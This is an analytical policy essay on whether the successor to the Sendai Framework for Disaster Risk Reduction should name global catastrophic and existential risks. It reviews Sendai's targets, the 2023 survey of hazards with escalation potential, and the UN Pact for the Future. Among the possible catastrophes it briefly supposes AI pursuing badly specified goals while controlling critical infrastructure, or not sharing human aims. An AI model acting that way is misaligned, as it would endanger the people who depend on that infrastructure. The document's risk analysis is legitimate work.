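# Bringing global catastrophic risk into a post-2030 successor to the Sendai Framework

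## The Sendai Framework and what ends in 2030

The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030 is a voluntary United Nations agreement under which countries try to reduce the harm disasters cause. It has seven global targets and four priorities, and it ends in 2030. Scientists in the Integrated Research on Disaster Risk programme expect governments to begin negotiating a successor in 2027 (*Accelerating the Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction*, 2026). Most of the people with a stake in those talks work on floods, earthquakes, storms and droughts. A smaller group studies catastrophes that could kill a large part of humanity, and some of them want the next agreement to cover those too.

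### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster risk reduction is the policy and practice that aims to prevent new disaster risk, reduce existing risk and strengthen resilience. Specialists divide disaster risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a harmful process or event, such as a river flooding a street. Exposure refers to the people, houses and cars in the hazard's way. Vulnerability covers the conditions that make them susceptible to harm. For example, a pensioner with bad knees and no insurance who lives in a basement flat may lose everything in a flood that leaves a family on the second floor with only a stairwell to mop.

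A town council can work on any of these. It can restore wetland upstream so that less water arrives, refuse permission to build on the flood plain, or warn the pensioner in person six hours before the river peaks. It can also raise the risk, without any change in the river, by approving a new housing estate on low ground.

### From Yokohama to Sendai

Japan hosted all three conferences that produced the present system. The first World Conference on Disaster Reduction met in Yokohama in 1994 and adopted a strategy with guidelines on prevention, preparedness and mitigation, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of the Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction (GPDRR2025)* (2025). In 1999 the UN General Assembly created an International Strategy for Disaster Reduction, with a secretariat to run it. In January 2005, weeks after the Indian Ocean tsunami, 168 states met in Kobe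 and adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action 2005–2015, which had five priorities. A 2011 review found that countries had passed laws and set up early warning systems under Hyogo, but lacked systematic risk assessments covering several hazards at once and had done too little at the local level. The third conference met in Sendai in March 2015 and adopted the present framework. Its main addition to Hyogo was a set of global targets.

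The Sendai Framework is not a treaty. The UN General Assembly endorsed it in June 2015, but no parliament had to ratify it, and a government that neglects it faces no penalty. Any force it has comes from national laws and budgets, and from the mild pressure governments feel when their poor figures are reported alongside their neighbours'.

The framework separates an expected outcome from a goal. In the UN's summary of the midterm review, which the World Federation of United Nations Associations reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), the outcome is a substantial reduction of disaster risk and losses, and the goal is to prevent new disaster risk and reduce the existing kind. Four priorities for action follow:

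1. Understanding disaster risk.
2. Strengthening disaster risk governance, which means clear mandates and coordination across ministries and levels of government.
3. Investing in disaster risk reduction for resilience.
4. Enhancing preparedness for effective response, and "Build Back Better" in recovery, so that what people rebuild after one disaster stands up better to the next.

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), which grew out of the 1999 secretariat, supports countries in this work and tracks their progress. It runs the Sendai Framework Monitor, a database in which governments report against 38 indicators, and organises the Global Platform, a large periodic meeting of governments, scientists and civil society. It cannot compel anyone to act. UNDRR's strategy for 2026–2030 concentrates on better risk data, support for local communities, finance, and preparation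 for recovery, according to a summary by the German disaster-reduction committee DKKV.

### The seven targets and the record so far

The seven targets are lettered A to G. UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics* has the newest figures for all of them, as of April 2026. By October 2025, 176 countries had reported on the targets, but only 87 had reported on all seven.

| Target | What governments agreed to aim for | What they have reported |
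|---|---|---|
| A | Fewer disaster deaths per 100,000 people | 0.75 a year in 2016–2025, against 2.12 in 2005–2014 |
| B | Fewer people affected per 100,000 | 2,449 a year, against 1,227 |
| C | Lower direct economic loss relative to GDP | Over $1 trillion in 2016–2025, or more than 0.3% of reporting countries' GDP |
| D | Less damage to critical infrastructure and basic services | 92,947 damaged or destroyed units and over 1.6 million service disruptions in 2016–2025 |
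| E | More countries with national and local risk reduction strategies | 151 countries with a national strategy, against 56 in 2015 |
| F | More international cooperation with developing countries | Under $1 billion in recorded financial flows in 2025 |
| G | Wider access to early warning systems that cover several hazards | 128 countries with such systems, against 55 in 2015 |

UN officials mention the fall in deaths before other achievements, but they give different figures for it. The co-chairs of the Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction, which met in Geneva in June 2025, reviewed reports from 167 countries. They wrote in the *Geneva call for disaster risk reduction* (2025) that mortality had halved over 25 years and that the number of countries with risk reduction strategies had doubled. "Halved" seems to come from a comparison that IRDR (2026) still used this September, in which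 average mortality fell by 49% between 2005–2014 and 2014–2023. UNDRR's current figure is a 65% fall. Moving the window forward by a year or two can hardly explain so large a difference, so governments have probably added to or revised the underlying data.

Counting deaths instead of using rates gives a third figure for the decline. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) reports that yearly deaths fell by 53%, from 88,185 in 2005–2014 to 41,023 in 2015–2024, while the rate per 100,000 fell by nearly 65%. These figures imply that the population covered grew by about 31% from one decade to the next. The world's population grew by about an eighth, so population growth explains only part of the difference, and the set of countries used to calculate the rate seems to have changed too.

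These caveats do not overturn the finding that fewer people die, but they do suggest treating the exact percentage with caution. A few enormous events can also dominate a ten-year average. Cyclone Nargis left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar in 2008, more than three years of deaths at the recent global average. It is even harder to say how much of the decline is due to Sendai. Earth Negotiations Bulletin credits better infrastructure, early warning and emergency response for part of it, but many countries would have improved all of these without a UN framework.

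The number of people affected, by contrast, has doubled. The UN Statistics Division attributes the rise to growing exposure and vulnerability, which it links to urbanisation, environmental degradation and climate change. Fuller reporting may also have raised the count, since a flooded village that would have gone unrecorded in 2007 is more likely to enter the database today.

Economic losses from disasters continue to rise, according to UNDRR's summary of the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015-2030* (2025), while UNDRR's *Annual Report 2025* describes them as stabilising relative to exposure. Both can be true, because there are many more buildings and factories to lose than there were twenty years ago. The totals are rough. Governments have reported a little over $1 trillion in direct losses across ten years, or about $100 billion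 a year, whereas the co-chairs in Geneva put direct losses above $200 billion a year and the total with indirect costs above $2.3 trillion. Prevention receives little money by comparison, with about 2% of development assistance going to disaster risk reduction.

IRDR finds clear improvement on targets A, E and G, and limited or no progress on B, C, D and F. That is slightly better than in 2023, when only A and E showed measurable gains, according to a student conference briefing by the National Model United Nations (NMUN, 2026). Kamal Kishore, the head of UNDRR, similarly told a meeting of UN agencies in July 2026 that the world remains off track on people affected, economic losses and infrastructure, according to UNDRR's *United Nations Senior Leaders call for stronger joint action* (2026).

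Of the targets that are improving, only Target A measures harm. Targets E and G count strategies and warning systems, and a country can have either on paper without being much safer. Sixty-two countries rate the effectiveness of their own warning systems as limited to moderate. The gains also haven't reached everyone equally. Landlocked developing countries have 5.1% of the population covered by the reports but 20.8% of the deaths. For the least developed countries, the figures are 12% and 28.7%.

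The 2023 midterm review gave governments a formal chance to change course. UNDRR coordinated the review, which drew on national consultations, submissions from outside government and eight thematic studies. The review found, as the co-chairs in Geneva later restated, that implementation was producing results but too slowly and unevenly, and that countries still lacked disaster data, technology, finance and resilient infrastructure. Ministers and diplomats then met in New York on 18–19 May 2023 and issued a political declaration that reaffirmed their commitment to implement Sendai in full and left the framework and its targets unchanged.

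So the larger changes wait until 2030, when the shared targets and priorities expire, along with the agreed basis on which governments report. UNDRR, which existed under another name before Sendai, would presumably continue, as would the 151 national strategies. But unless governments agree on something new, there would be no shared standard to measure those strategies against.

### Risks on a larger scale

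Global catastrophic risk is the risk of catastrophic loss of life and well-being worldwide. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of 10% or more of humanity, which today would mean more than 800 million people. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible worldwide collapse of society. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The hazards that researchers study include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, very large volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence.

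The 10% threshold is a convention, since nothing changes in kind at that point. It mostly helps people from different disciplines think of the same size of event. In the introduction to their 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested a far lower threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses.

COVID-19 falls between those two thresholds. Governments reported about 7 million deaths from it to the World Health Organization, a little under 0.1% of the world's population. The organisation estimated about 15 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, for 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2%. The pandemic was a global catastrophe on Bostrom and Ćirković's measure, but its death toll was roughly 50 to 100 times too small to meet the 10% threshold.

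Even so, COVID-19 was far larger than anything in the Sendai statistics. UNDRR leaves it out of its headline figures for deaths and people affected. Those figures average 37,900 deaths a year, or 379,000 over the decade, and the official COVID-19 toll is about eighteen times the decade's total. Target A alone therefore suggests that disasters became much less deadly, which is true of floods and storms but leaves out the pandemic.

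Sendai's wording is broad enough to cover biological and technological hazards, but a few other hazards cause most of the losses that governments deal with each year. According to the Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction, earthquakes, floods, storms, droughts and heatwaves caused over 95% of direct disaster losses in the past two decades. This could be a good reason to keep the next agreement on the hazards that hurt people every year, particularly while four of the seven targets are going badly. It could also be a reason to be wary of loss records, since twenty years is a short time to observe a rare event and no record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. Governments will need to agree on some text for the years after 2030, and they will have to decide what, if anything, it should say about global catastrophic risk.

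## The case for naming global catastrophic risk in the successor

The people who want the next agreement to cover global catastrophic risk are mostly existential-risk researchers. They include staff at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that works on UN policy. They seldom set out the whole argument in one place, but at its strongest it goes roughly like this:

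1. A few worst-case events account for most of the harm that disasters could do.
2. New technology is making some of these events more likely.
3. Governments built their systems for managing risk around events that happen fairly often and stay a manageable size.
4. The disaster risk reduction system already has a broad mandate, contacts in most governments and a shared vocabulary for risk.
5. So the successor to the Sendai Framework should name global catastrophic risks and ask governments to reduce them.

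Someone could agree that the worst cases matter, that technology is making them more likely and that governments are unprepared, and still think disaster officials are the wrong people to deal with nuclear war or a dangerous AI system. The case for naming these risks in the successor therefore depends largely on what the disaster system could add.

### How much the worst cases matter

The disasters in the Sendai statistics kill about 41,000 people a year. At that rate, they would take nearly 20,000 years to kill 800 million people, or 10% of humanity. So if the chance of an event on that scale is above 1 in 20,000 a year, or about 0.5% a century, it adds more expected deaths (deaths multiplied by their probability) than all the disaster deaths governments now report under Target A.

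Forecasts for some of the possible triggers are much higher than that. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed people when harvests fail worldwide. According to its paper *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures*, the chance this century is over 10% for each of a large eruption that changes the climate, a nuclear war, and a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards. If the chance of nuclear war is 10%, the risk reaches 0.5% even if only one such war in twenty would kill 800 million people.

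Many of the deaths would come from hunger. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that up to 5 billion people could starve after a nuclear war, because smoke and soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. It also cites research estimating that a volcanic eruption of magnitude 7 or more would reduce food intake for 1 billion to 2.9 billion people, and it puts the chance of an eruption that size at 1 in 6 per century.

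The 1 in 6 figure is the chance that a magnitude 7 eruption happens at all, whatever harm it does. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, contrast it with the 1 in 10,000 that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in *The Precipice* (2020), and suggest that low estimates like Ord's lead funders to neglect volcanoes. But Ord was estimating the chance that an eruption causes an existential catastrophe, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Tambora, which erupted in Indonesia in 1815, was about magnitude 7. It ruined harvests in Europe and North America the following year but killed far less than a tenth of humanity.

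History also gives little basis for estimating the probabilities. Sundaram and Mani count only the Black Death and, more doubtfully, the prehistoric eruption of Toba as events that passed the 10% threshold. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 5.4% of the world's population by the highest estimate.

Even so, the worst cases outweigh ordinary disasters at quite low probabilities, and this seems to me the most secure part of the argument.

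The arithmetic does not show how much governments could reduce the risk, which they would need to know before moving any money away from flood defences.

### Technology and the odds

UNDRR has published, under its own name, the view that technology is raising these risks. Its thematic study for the midterm review, *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), covers biotechnology and artificial intelligence. In the summary, UNDRR reports growing evidence that technological development is making an existential catastrophe more likely, and adds that the people who govern risk are finding it harder to keep up. Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert of the Simon Institute wrote the study with 13 others, and the institute published it, according to a footnote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

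The study recommends that governments pursue "risk informed development", a phrase from its subtitle. Stauffer and colleagues, who cite the study, explain that investment in infrastructure, armed forces and technology creates risks as well as opportunities, so governments should consider the worst global outcomes when they decide what to invest in. UNDRR presented the study as a contribution to the review of the present framework, so reading it as a proposal for the period after 2030 requires a small inference.

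The most concrete evidence comes from biology. In 2011 two research groups made strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread more easily among mammals than the natural virus, which started a long argument about whether anyone should do such work. An accident or a theft could have released a pathogen that did not exist a few years earlier. For AI, Stauffer and colleagues relied more on foresight. They worried that AI could help people design pathogens, push a military crisis towards nuclear use, or pursue badly specified goals while controlling critical infrastructure. Their examples of powerful systems in 2023 were ChatGPT and DeepMind's Gato. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

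Nobody can measure a trend in events that have never happened, so estimates of the total risk are judgements. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Sundaram and Mani report that critics object that these numbers are subjective and make too little use of the evidence. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that technology has added ways for a catastrophe to start, and that societies have had little time to learn to prevent them.

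### The survey of hazards that could escalate

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* is the most detailed attempt to connect these worries to the disaster system. UNDRR, the International Science Council, the Cambridge centre and the Simon Institute published it in September 2023. Two of its seven authors worked at the Simon Institute, two at the Cambridge centre, and one each at UNDRR, the Science Council and University College London.

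Stauffer and colleagues studied how a hazard grows into a catastrophe, since earlier definitions mostly described the end result, such as the number of deaths. A hazard has escalation potential if it could set off a cascade that ends in global catastrophe, given the right exposure and vulnerability. The team reviewed publications that explicitly mention global catastrophic or existential risk and held two online consultations, one in September 2022 to refine the approach and another in March 2023 to discuss the results.

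Between the consultations, the team surveyed experts on the 302 hazards in the Hazard Information Profiles, the standard catalogue that UNDRR and the Science Council keep. It sent the survey to specialists in all eight hazard types, through expert groups linked to UNDRR, and asked which hazards might escalate and how. It used 254 responses from people in government, universities, companies, civil society and international bodies. Among those who answered about each hazard, the team calculated the share who said it might escalate. It then selected the ten hazards with the highest shares, excluding any with fewer than five answers.

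| Hazard | How it could spread or worsen |
|---|---|
| Volcanic gases and aerosols | Particles reflect sunlight, sometimes for a decade or more, and harvests fail |
| Deadly pandemics | A natural or engineered pathogen overwhelms health care and disrupts economies |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Drugs stop working, so an outbreak is more likely to become an epidemic |
| Harmful algal blooms | Toxins and low oxygen kill fish and contaminate seafood |
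| Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Smoke and soot block sunlight and cause famine |
| Radiation agents | Fallout or a reactor accident contaminates large areas for long periods |
| Infrastructure disruption | Failures in power or communications spread to the services that need them |
| Internet of things hazards | Attacks on connected devices disrupt hospitals, banks and energy supply |
| International armed conflict | A war draws in more countries and may turn nuclear |
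| Environmental degradation from conflict | Damaged land and failing institutions feed further instability |

The ranking is based on the percentage of respondents who agreed that a hazard could escalate, so a hazard that few people rated can rank high. All 26 people who gave an answer on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, so it scored 100%. Flash floods had more supporters (38) but scored 49% because 39 people disagreed. A hazard with six votes in favour and none against would rank above one with 60 in favour and five against. The team also set no minimum level of agreement and took the ten highest-ranked hazards.

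Some of the results look odd for a list of potential global catastrophes. Algal blooms can ruin fisheries and poison people, but Stauffer and colleagues don't describe how they could kill a tenth of humanity. Asteroid impact is missing from the top ten, although the catalogue includes near-Earth objects and the team uses an asteroid as its example of an event that could cause extinction directly. Respondents may have taken "escalation" to mean something milder than the definition.

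Stauffer and colleagues added climate change and AI to the final list after respondents pointed out that the catalogue did not represent either. They treat both as processes that create or amplify other hazards. Climate change, for example, can disrupt food supplies, damage infrastructure and make pandemics more likely, which leaves governments with less capacity for everything else. The team also considers AI an existential risk in its own right. But neither went through the vote that selected the other ten, so the survey does not measure how many experts agreed about them.

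The Simon Institute paid for the literature review and the survey, as the publication states. Some caution is reasonable, because two of the institute's staff were co-authors and the institute works to bring such risks to the UN's attention. The survey's design is probably a bigger problem than its funding. The respondents came from UNDRR's expert networks, so they had no obvious reason to favour the existential-risk field, but they were not a random sample, and many hazards may have had only a few raters. The survey is decent evidence that disaster specialists think some familiar hazards could escalate, but it gives no probability for any of them.

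### From shared traits to circuit-breakers

Stauffer and colleagues then looked for traits that these hazards share, reasoning that governments could prepare for those traits even when they cannot predict the next hazard. They found ten. The hazards tend to grow exponentially, reach the whole world and cascade from one sector into others. They can change societies irreversibly, overwhelm the capacity to respond and erode the trust that cooperation needs. They are also uncertain, they require several governments to share responsibility, and many of them come from technology or have no precedent.

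The team matched each trait with a weakness in governance and a past disaster that exposed it. They paired exponential growth with poor preparedness, citing the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, when the World Health Organization and the affected countries reacted slowly and over 11,000 people died. They paired cascades with poor coordination, citing Fukushima in 2011, where an earthquake and tsunami led to a nuclear accident and regulators, the plant's operator and the government failed to share information. Their example of overwhelmed capacity was Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,200 people in the United States in 2005.

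They conclude from this that current systems suit events of "known frequency and manageable severity" and are unfit for the worst cases. The examples do show governments struggling with large surprises, but those surprises were tiny next to the 10% threshold, so the conclusion requires a long extrapolation. The traits also fit some hazards much better than others. A volcanic eruption has no technological origin and does not spread itself as a virus does, so a plan built around all ten traits would fit it badly.

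Respondents to a UN survey of over 1,100 people in 136 countries rated technological risks, including harm from AI, as very important and among those that multilateral institutions are least prepared for, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Sundaram and Mani find that governments usually manage catastrophic risks one hazard at a time and often without enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no way to verify that members comply.

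Asteroids are a partial exception. Since 2013, governments and space agencies have had an international network to track dangerous objects and a group to plan missions against them. Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024, and in January 2025 the estimated chance that it would hit Earth passed 1%, which activated the warning network. Its members shared information with governments and organised more observations, and by April 2025 they had ruled the danger out. So countries can prepare together for a rare, extreme event, at least when scientists can see the hazard coming and no country benefits from it.

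The most practical idea in *Hazards with Escalation Potential* is the "circuit-breaker", an action that slows or stops escalation. Stauffer and colleagues say little about specific circuit-breakers, but an asteroid scenario that Sundaram and Mani take from earlier Cambridge work shows how they might operate. The asteroid becomes a global catastrophe only if nobody can deflect it, its dust spreads around the world, and the dust makes the food supply collapse. A space agency could stop the escalation at the start by deflecting the asteroid. Food ministries could stop it near the end with reserves and crops that tolerate low light, and the same preparations would help after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war.

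This overlap supports the team's recommendation that researchers study how past disasters grew, build escalation into their models and look for measures that work against several hazards. Stauffer and colleagues want governments to:

- add actions that halt escalation to their existing contingency plans, and test those plans regularly;
- give more attention to hazards with the greatest escalation potential, since ordinary risk assessments favour likely and frequent events;
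- plan jointly with other governments and the private sector, and help countries with less capacity.

They also claim that preparing for realistic worst cases makes societies more resilient to all disasters. This is plausible for food reserves and hospitals, but much less so for asteroid deflection. None of the recommendations mentions an agreement after 2030. UNDRR later held an online event, the *Global Risk Dialogue*, to discuss the findings with officials and researchers. Its programme included a call for policymakers to close the gaps in governance, which also did not mention a successor.

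### What the disaster system could add

UNDRR already considers both existential risk and technological hazards to be within Sendai's scope. The best reason for the successor to name them is probably that being in scope has changed little. None of the seven targets mentions global catastrophe, and UNDRR leaves even COVID-19 out of its headline figures. A government could meet every target without considering how to feed its population during a nuclear winter.

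The system also has assets that a new institution would take years to build. National disaster strategies exist in 151 countries, which could each add a chapter on global catastrophic risk, and 176 countries have reported data on at least some of the targets. The disaster field's division of risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability is also useful, because research on global catastrophic risk has concentrated on hazards. Stauffer and colleagues adopted the field's terms partly to correct this. For example, a small country that imports most of its grain can do little about the hazard of nuclear war, but it can reduce its vulnerability by storing food and arranging alternative suppliers.

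The United States has tried something similar at national level. In 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years. Prompted by the Act, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND assessed the risks from AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Disaster officials can evidently help to organise such work, although one rich country's experience is weak evidence of what a ministry with a dozen staff could manage.

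Stauffer and colleagues, who made the fullest case for attention to global catastrophic risks, write that central parts of government will probably have to deal with them, so as not to burden emergency and disaster authorities further. This advice complicates the case for using the disaster system, but the two are compatible if the successor asks governments as a whole to assess these risks and leaves each one to decide who does it. A prime minister's office could then lead on AI or nuclear war while the disaster agency worked on food, shelter and communications.

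### Proposals for the years after 2030

The clearest request for a change to the next Sendai Framework appeared before the studies of 2023. *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* (2022), a paper from the Cambridge centre, combines global catastrophic risk with the planetary boundaries, nine limits within which human societies can safely use the Earth's natural systems. It sorts possible futures into four scenarios, according to whether the boundaries hold and whether global catastrophes are likely:

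- In Stable Earth, the boundaries mostly hold and catastrophes are unlikely. All seven Sendai targets are achievable.
- In Earth Under Uncertainty, the boundaries mostly hold but catastrophes are likely or already happening. Targets A to D, which measure harm, become uncertain.
- In Earth Under Threat, humanity has crossed the boundaries but catastrophes are still unlikely. Reducing the number of people affected is out of reach, and the other three harm targets are uncertain.
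- In Global Collapse, humanity has crossed the boundaries and catastrophes are likely. No target is achievable.

The paper argues that without ambitious policy, both middle scenarios drift towards collapse. It recommends that the next Sendai Framework and the next set of development goals include targets and data on global catastrophic risk and the planetary boundaries.

The scenarios illustrate this proposal more than they test it. The ratings are judgements that don't rest on a model or probabilities, and a collapsed society would miss its targets almost by definition. The paper also uses Bostrom and Ćirković's much lower threshold, so its proposal would cover many more events than a 10% threshold would. The two middle scenarios are more informative. In both, the targets for national strategies, international cooperation and early warning remain achievable, so governments could meet them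 while catastrophes were already happening. Environmental conditions have also worsened. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Lopez-Claros and Miller, 2026) cites research that humanity has now breached seven of the nine planetary boundaries.

Sundaram and Mani's review came out in May 2025, but UNDRR and the Science Council commissioned it as background for *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, so it is not a follow-up to the 2023 work. It compares definitions and identifies gaps in governance, particularly for AI, but does not propose anything for after 2030. It also shows how geographically concentrated the field is, with researchers in the United States and Britain accounting for 64.8% of the publications it counts and those in Africa for 1.1%.

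These works corroborate one another less than their number suggests. Stauffer and Seifert worked on both 2023 publications. Sundaram and Mani co-wrote one of them and the review that informed it, and their Cambridge centre published the scenario paper. A fairly small group has made the case, with help from UNDRR, and support from outside that group would strengthen it more.

More recent publications by organisations in the field are general, and using any of them to argue for particular wording in the successor would be an inference. ALLFED's *2025–2026 Organizational Strategy* prioritises resilient food systems and describes an international community struggling to prepare. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* covers climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and asteroids. In its *Conclusion*, the foundation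 warns that diplomacy and regulation are too slow and fragmented to keep pace with technology. *The hard landing* (2025), a blog post about the UN's Global Platform, deals more directly with the disaster system and argues for joining disaster risk reduction with research on systemic risk, which spreads through connections between systems.

Some of the people most worried about AI are seeking agreements outside the disaster framework. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances in AI until developers can proceed safely. Founding Fuel's *Why AI needs a new safety architecture* (2026) describes another proposal, a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks with shared definitions and minimum safeguards. Such agreements would aim to stop a dangerous system from being built, which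 a voluntary disaster framework could hardly do. The framework could still help governments prepare to keep food, power and hospitals going if prevention failed.

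## The United Nations future-generations agenda as a source of the mandate

A diplomat who wants the next disaster agreement to cover catastrophic risk will look for wording that other governments have already accepted, and the UN has produced a good deal of it. Between 2021 and 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to recognise duties to people not yet born and to prepare for catastrophic and existential risks. In September 2024, they adopted the Pact for the Future and the Declaration on Future Generations, which partly meet these requests. Supporters of a wider successor to Sendai can argue that governments have therefore already accepted the principle. But governments did not write these texts as instructions for a disaster agreement, so the argument depends on exactly what they agreed to and what they left out.

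### Duties to people not yet born

Day (2024), in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to ‘Human Proof’*, a paper for United Nations University, argues that a life on the other side of the world is worth as much as the reader's own, and that distance in time should matter no more than distance in space. Yet governments answer only to people alive today. Someone born in 2090 cannot vote against a decision made in 2026, such as one on nuclear waste or research on dangerous pathogens.

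Day also thinks people are badly equipped to correct this bias. They favour the present, judge dangers by what they have lived through and rush from one crisis to the next. They can't care a thousand times more about a harm that is a thousand times larger. They also tend to wait for the kind of scientific consensus that took decades to form on smoking, but researchers can't run repeated trials of an event that would end the world.

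International agreement matters to the argument because human survival is a global public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the cost to others. For example, a government that spends heavily on preventing pandemics also protects neighbouring countries, which do not reimburse it.

Some philosophers go further and count the trillions of people who might live if humanity survives. Day avoids this because numbers that large could outweigh the needs of people alive now. He relies instead on the weaker premise that it would be very bad to end humanity or to make later lives miserable. A diplomat can accept this premise without a theory of population ethics, but it isn't enough to determine how much to spend. Philosophers also disagree about whether extinction wrongs future people, since they would never exist.

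Duties to later generations matter most for extinction and permanent collapse, the catastrophes disaster ministries have the least experience with. If a pandemic killed a billion people but societies recovered within a few decades, most of the loss would fall on people alive at the time, and a simple count of expected deaths would already justify preparing for it.

### What Guterres proposed in 2021

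In their September 2020 declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, member states asked Guterres for recommendations on current and future challenges. He responded with *Our Common Agenda* (2021). He wrote that earlier texts had recognised duties to future generations but had not necessarily led to meaningful steps, and that short-term calculation still dominated policy. He noted that the UN expects 10.9 billion people to be born by the end of the century, mostly in Africa and Asia.

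His passage on major risks matters most here. He wrote that nuclear weapons had given humanity the power to cause its own extinction, and that technology, climate change and diseases spreading from animals had created further risks of catastrophe. He called for an effort to "better define and identify the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks that we face". He added that governments should not wait for agreed definitions before acting, because preparation costs little compared with failure. They should also make preparations that would work for any type of crisis, since the next one could be a pandemic, a war, a cyberattack or a technology gone wrong.

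He then proposed several new arrangements:

- a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years;
- a Futures Lab, to help the UN and governments think about the long term;
- a Special Envoy for Future Generations, to represent people born over the coming century;
- a Declaration on Future Generations, to set out what governments owe them;
- an Emergency Platform, to bring leaders together in a global crisis.

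Reports by the Secretary-General do not bind governments, so these proposals were requests. Most of them needed member states' consent or funding.

### How the Emergency Platform would have worked

Guterres set out the platform in detail in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). He defined a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a large share of the world's population and causes further damage across several sectors. He counted two so far this century, COVID-19 and the cost-of-living crisis of 2022. He also listed possible future shocks, including pandemics, releases of a biological agent, large cyberattacks and major events in outer space. The list omitted war and nuclear events, which he had named in 2021.

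In 2021 Guterres wanted a sufficiently large crisis to trigger the platform automatically. The 2023 version kept the word "automatically" but gave the decision to the Secretary-General, who would first consult the president of the General Assembly, the governments and agencies concerned and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council. Activation would be automatic mainly in that the Assembly would grant standing authority and not have to vote again during the crisis.

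Four considerations would guide the decision: how severe the crisis was, how many people and countries it reached, how many sectors it involved, and whether an existing body could handle it. Guterres gave no numerical threshold for any of them. This left room for judgement in unforeseen situations, but also meant governments could not tell in advance when a Secretary-General would use the power.

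If a volcanic eruption had ruined harvests on several continents, the Secretary-General could have called together grain exporters, development banks, shipping companies and the UN's food agencies, asked each for specific commitments, and reported to the Assembly on the work. Staff on loan from other agencies would have run the operation for a fixed period, which the Secretary-General could have extended.

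The platform could not have ordered an exporter to sell grain. Each state would have kept primary responsibility for people in its territory, and each agency would have stayed accountable to its own governing body. The platform would not have replaced the Security Council or had permanent staff, and existing budgets would have covered its initial running costs.

Guterres had already done something similar without standing authority. In April 2022 he set up a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, and the General Assembly welcomed it the following month. So the new power would mainly have made such a response faster and more predictable. This is useful when harvests are failing, but it is far from creating a world emergency government.

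### What governments adopted in 2024

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) at the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 September 2024. The Compact and the Declaration are annexes to the Pact. Near the start of the Pact, the leaders wrote that they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". This is the most useful sentence in the three texts for anyone seeking a mandate, because governments themselves used the words "catastrophic" and "existential", but it describes the risks without committing governments to anything.

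The promises are in the numbered actions and paragraphs, where the language is more cautious.

| Subject | What Guterres proposed | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic and existential risks | An effort to define and identify them | The terms appear in the Pact's opening, without definitions |
| Complex global shocks | Standing authority for the Secretary-General to convene an Emergency Platform | A request that he "consider approaches" to a stronger response, "within existing authorities" |
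| Special Envoy for Future Generations | An appointment | States "take note" of the proposal |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Specific duties, with a way to monitor how governments handle long-term challenges | Broad pledges, a report by the Secretary-General and a review meeting |

Action 54 of the Pact deals with complex global shocks but no longer includes the Emergency Platform. Governments kept most of Guterres's definition but required that a shock affect a significant proportion of countries as well as of the world's population. They added that an armed conflict does not by itself count as a shock, although its effects across several sectors might. They also made national ownership and consent guiding principles and told the Secretary-General not to duplicate the work of existing bodies.

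In the Declaration, states pledged to reduce disaster risk and build resilience (paragraph 18), to mitigate the risks of new technologies through governance at all levels (paragraph 19), and to invest in preparing for future global shocks while ensuring that the poorest do not bear a disproportionate share of the cost (paragraph 27). None of its commitments or actions mentions existential risk. *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (2023), a paper that advocates produced early in the process, had proposed managing existential risks as one of just four subjects for the text. It had also proposed a permanent UN forum on future generations, but governments agreed to one high-level meeting instead.

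The General Assembly agreed in 2001 that "take note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, so governments left the Secretary-General free to pursue an envoy without endorsing the idea.

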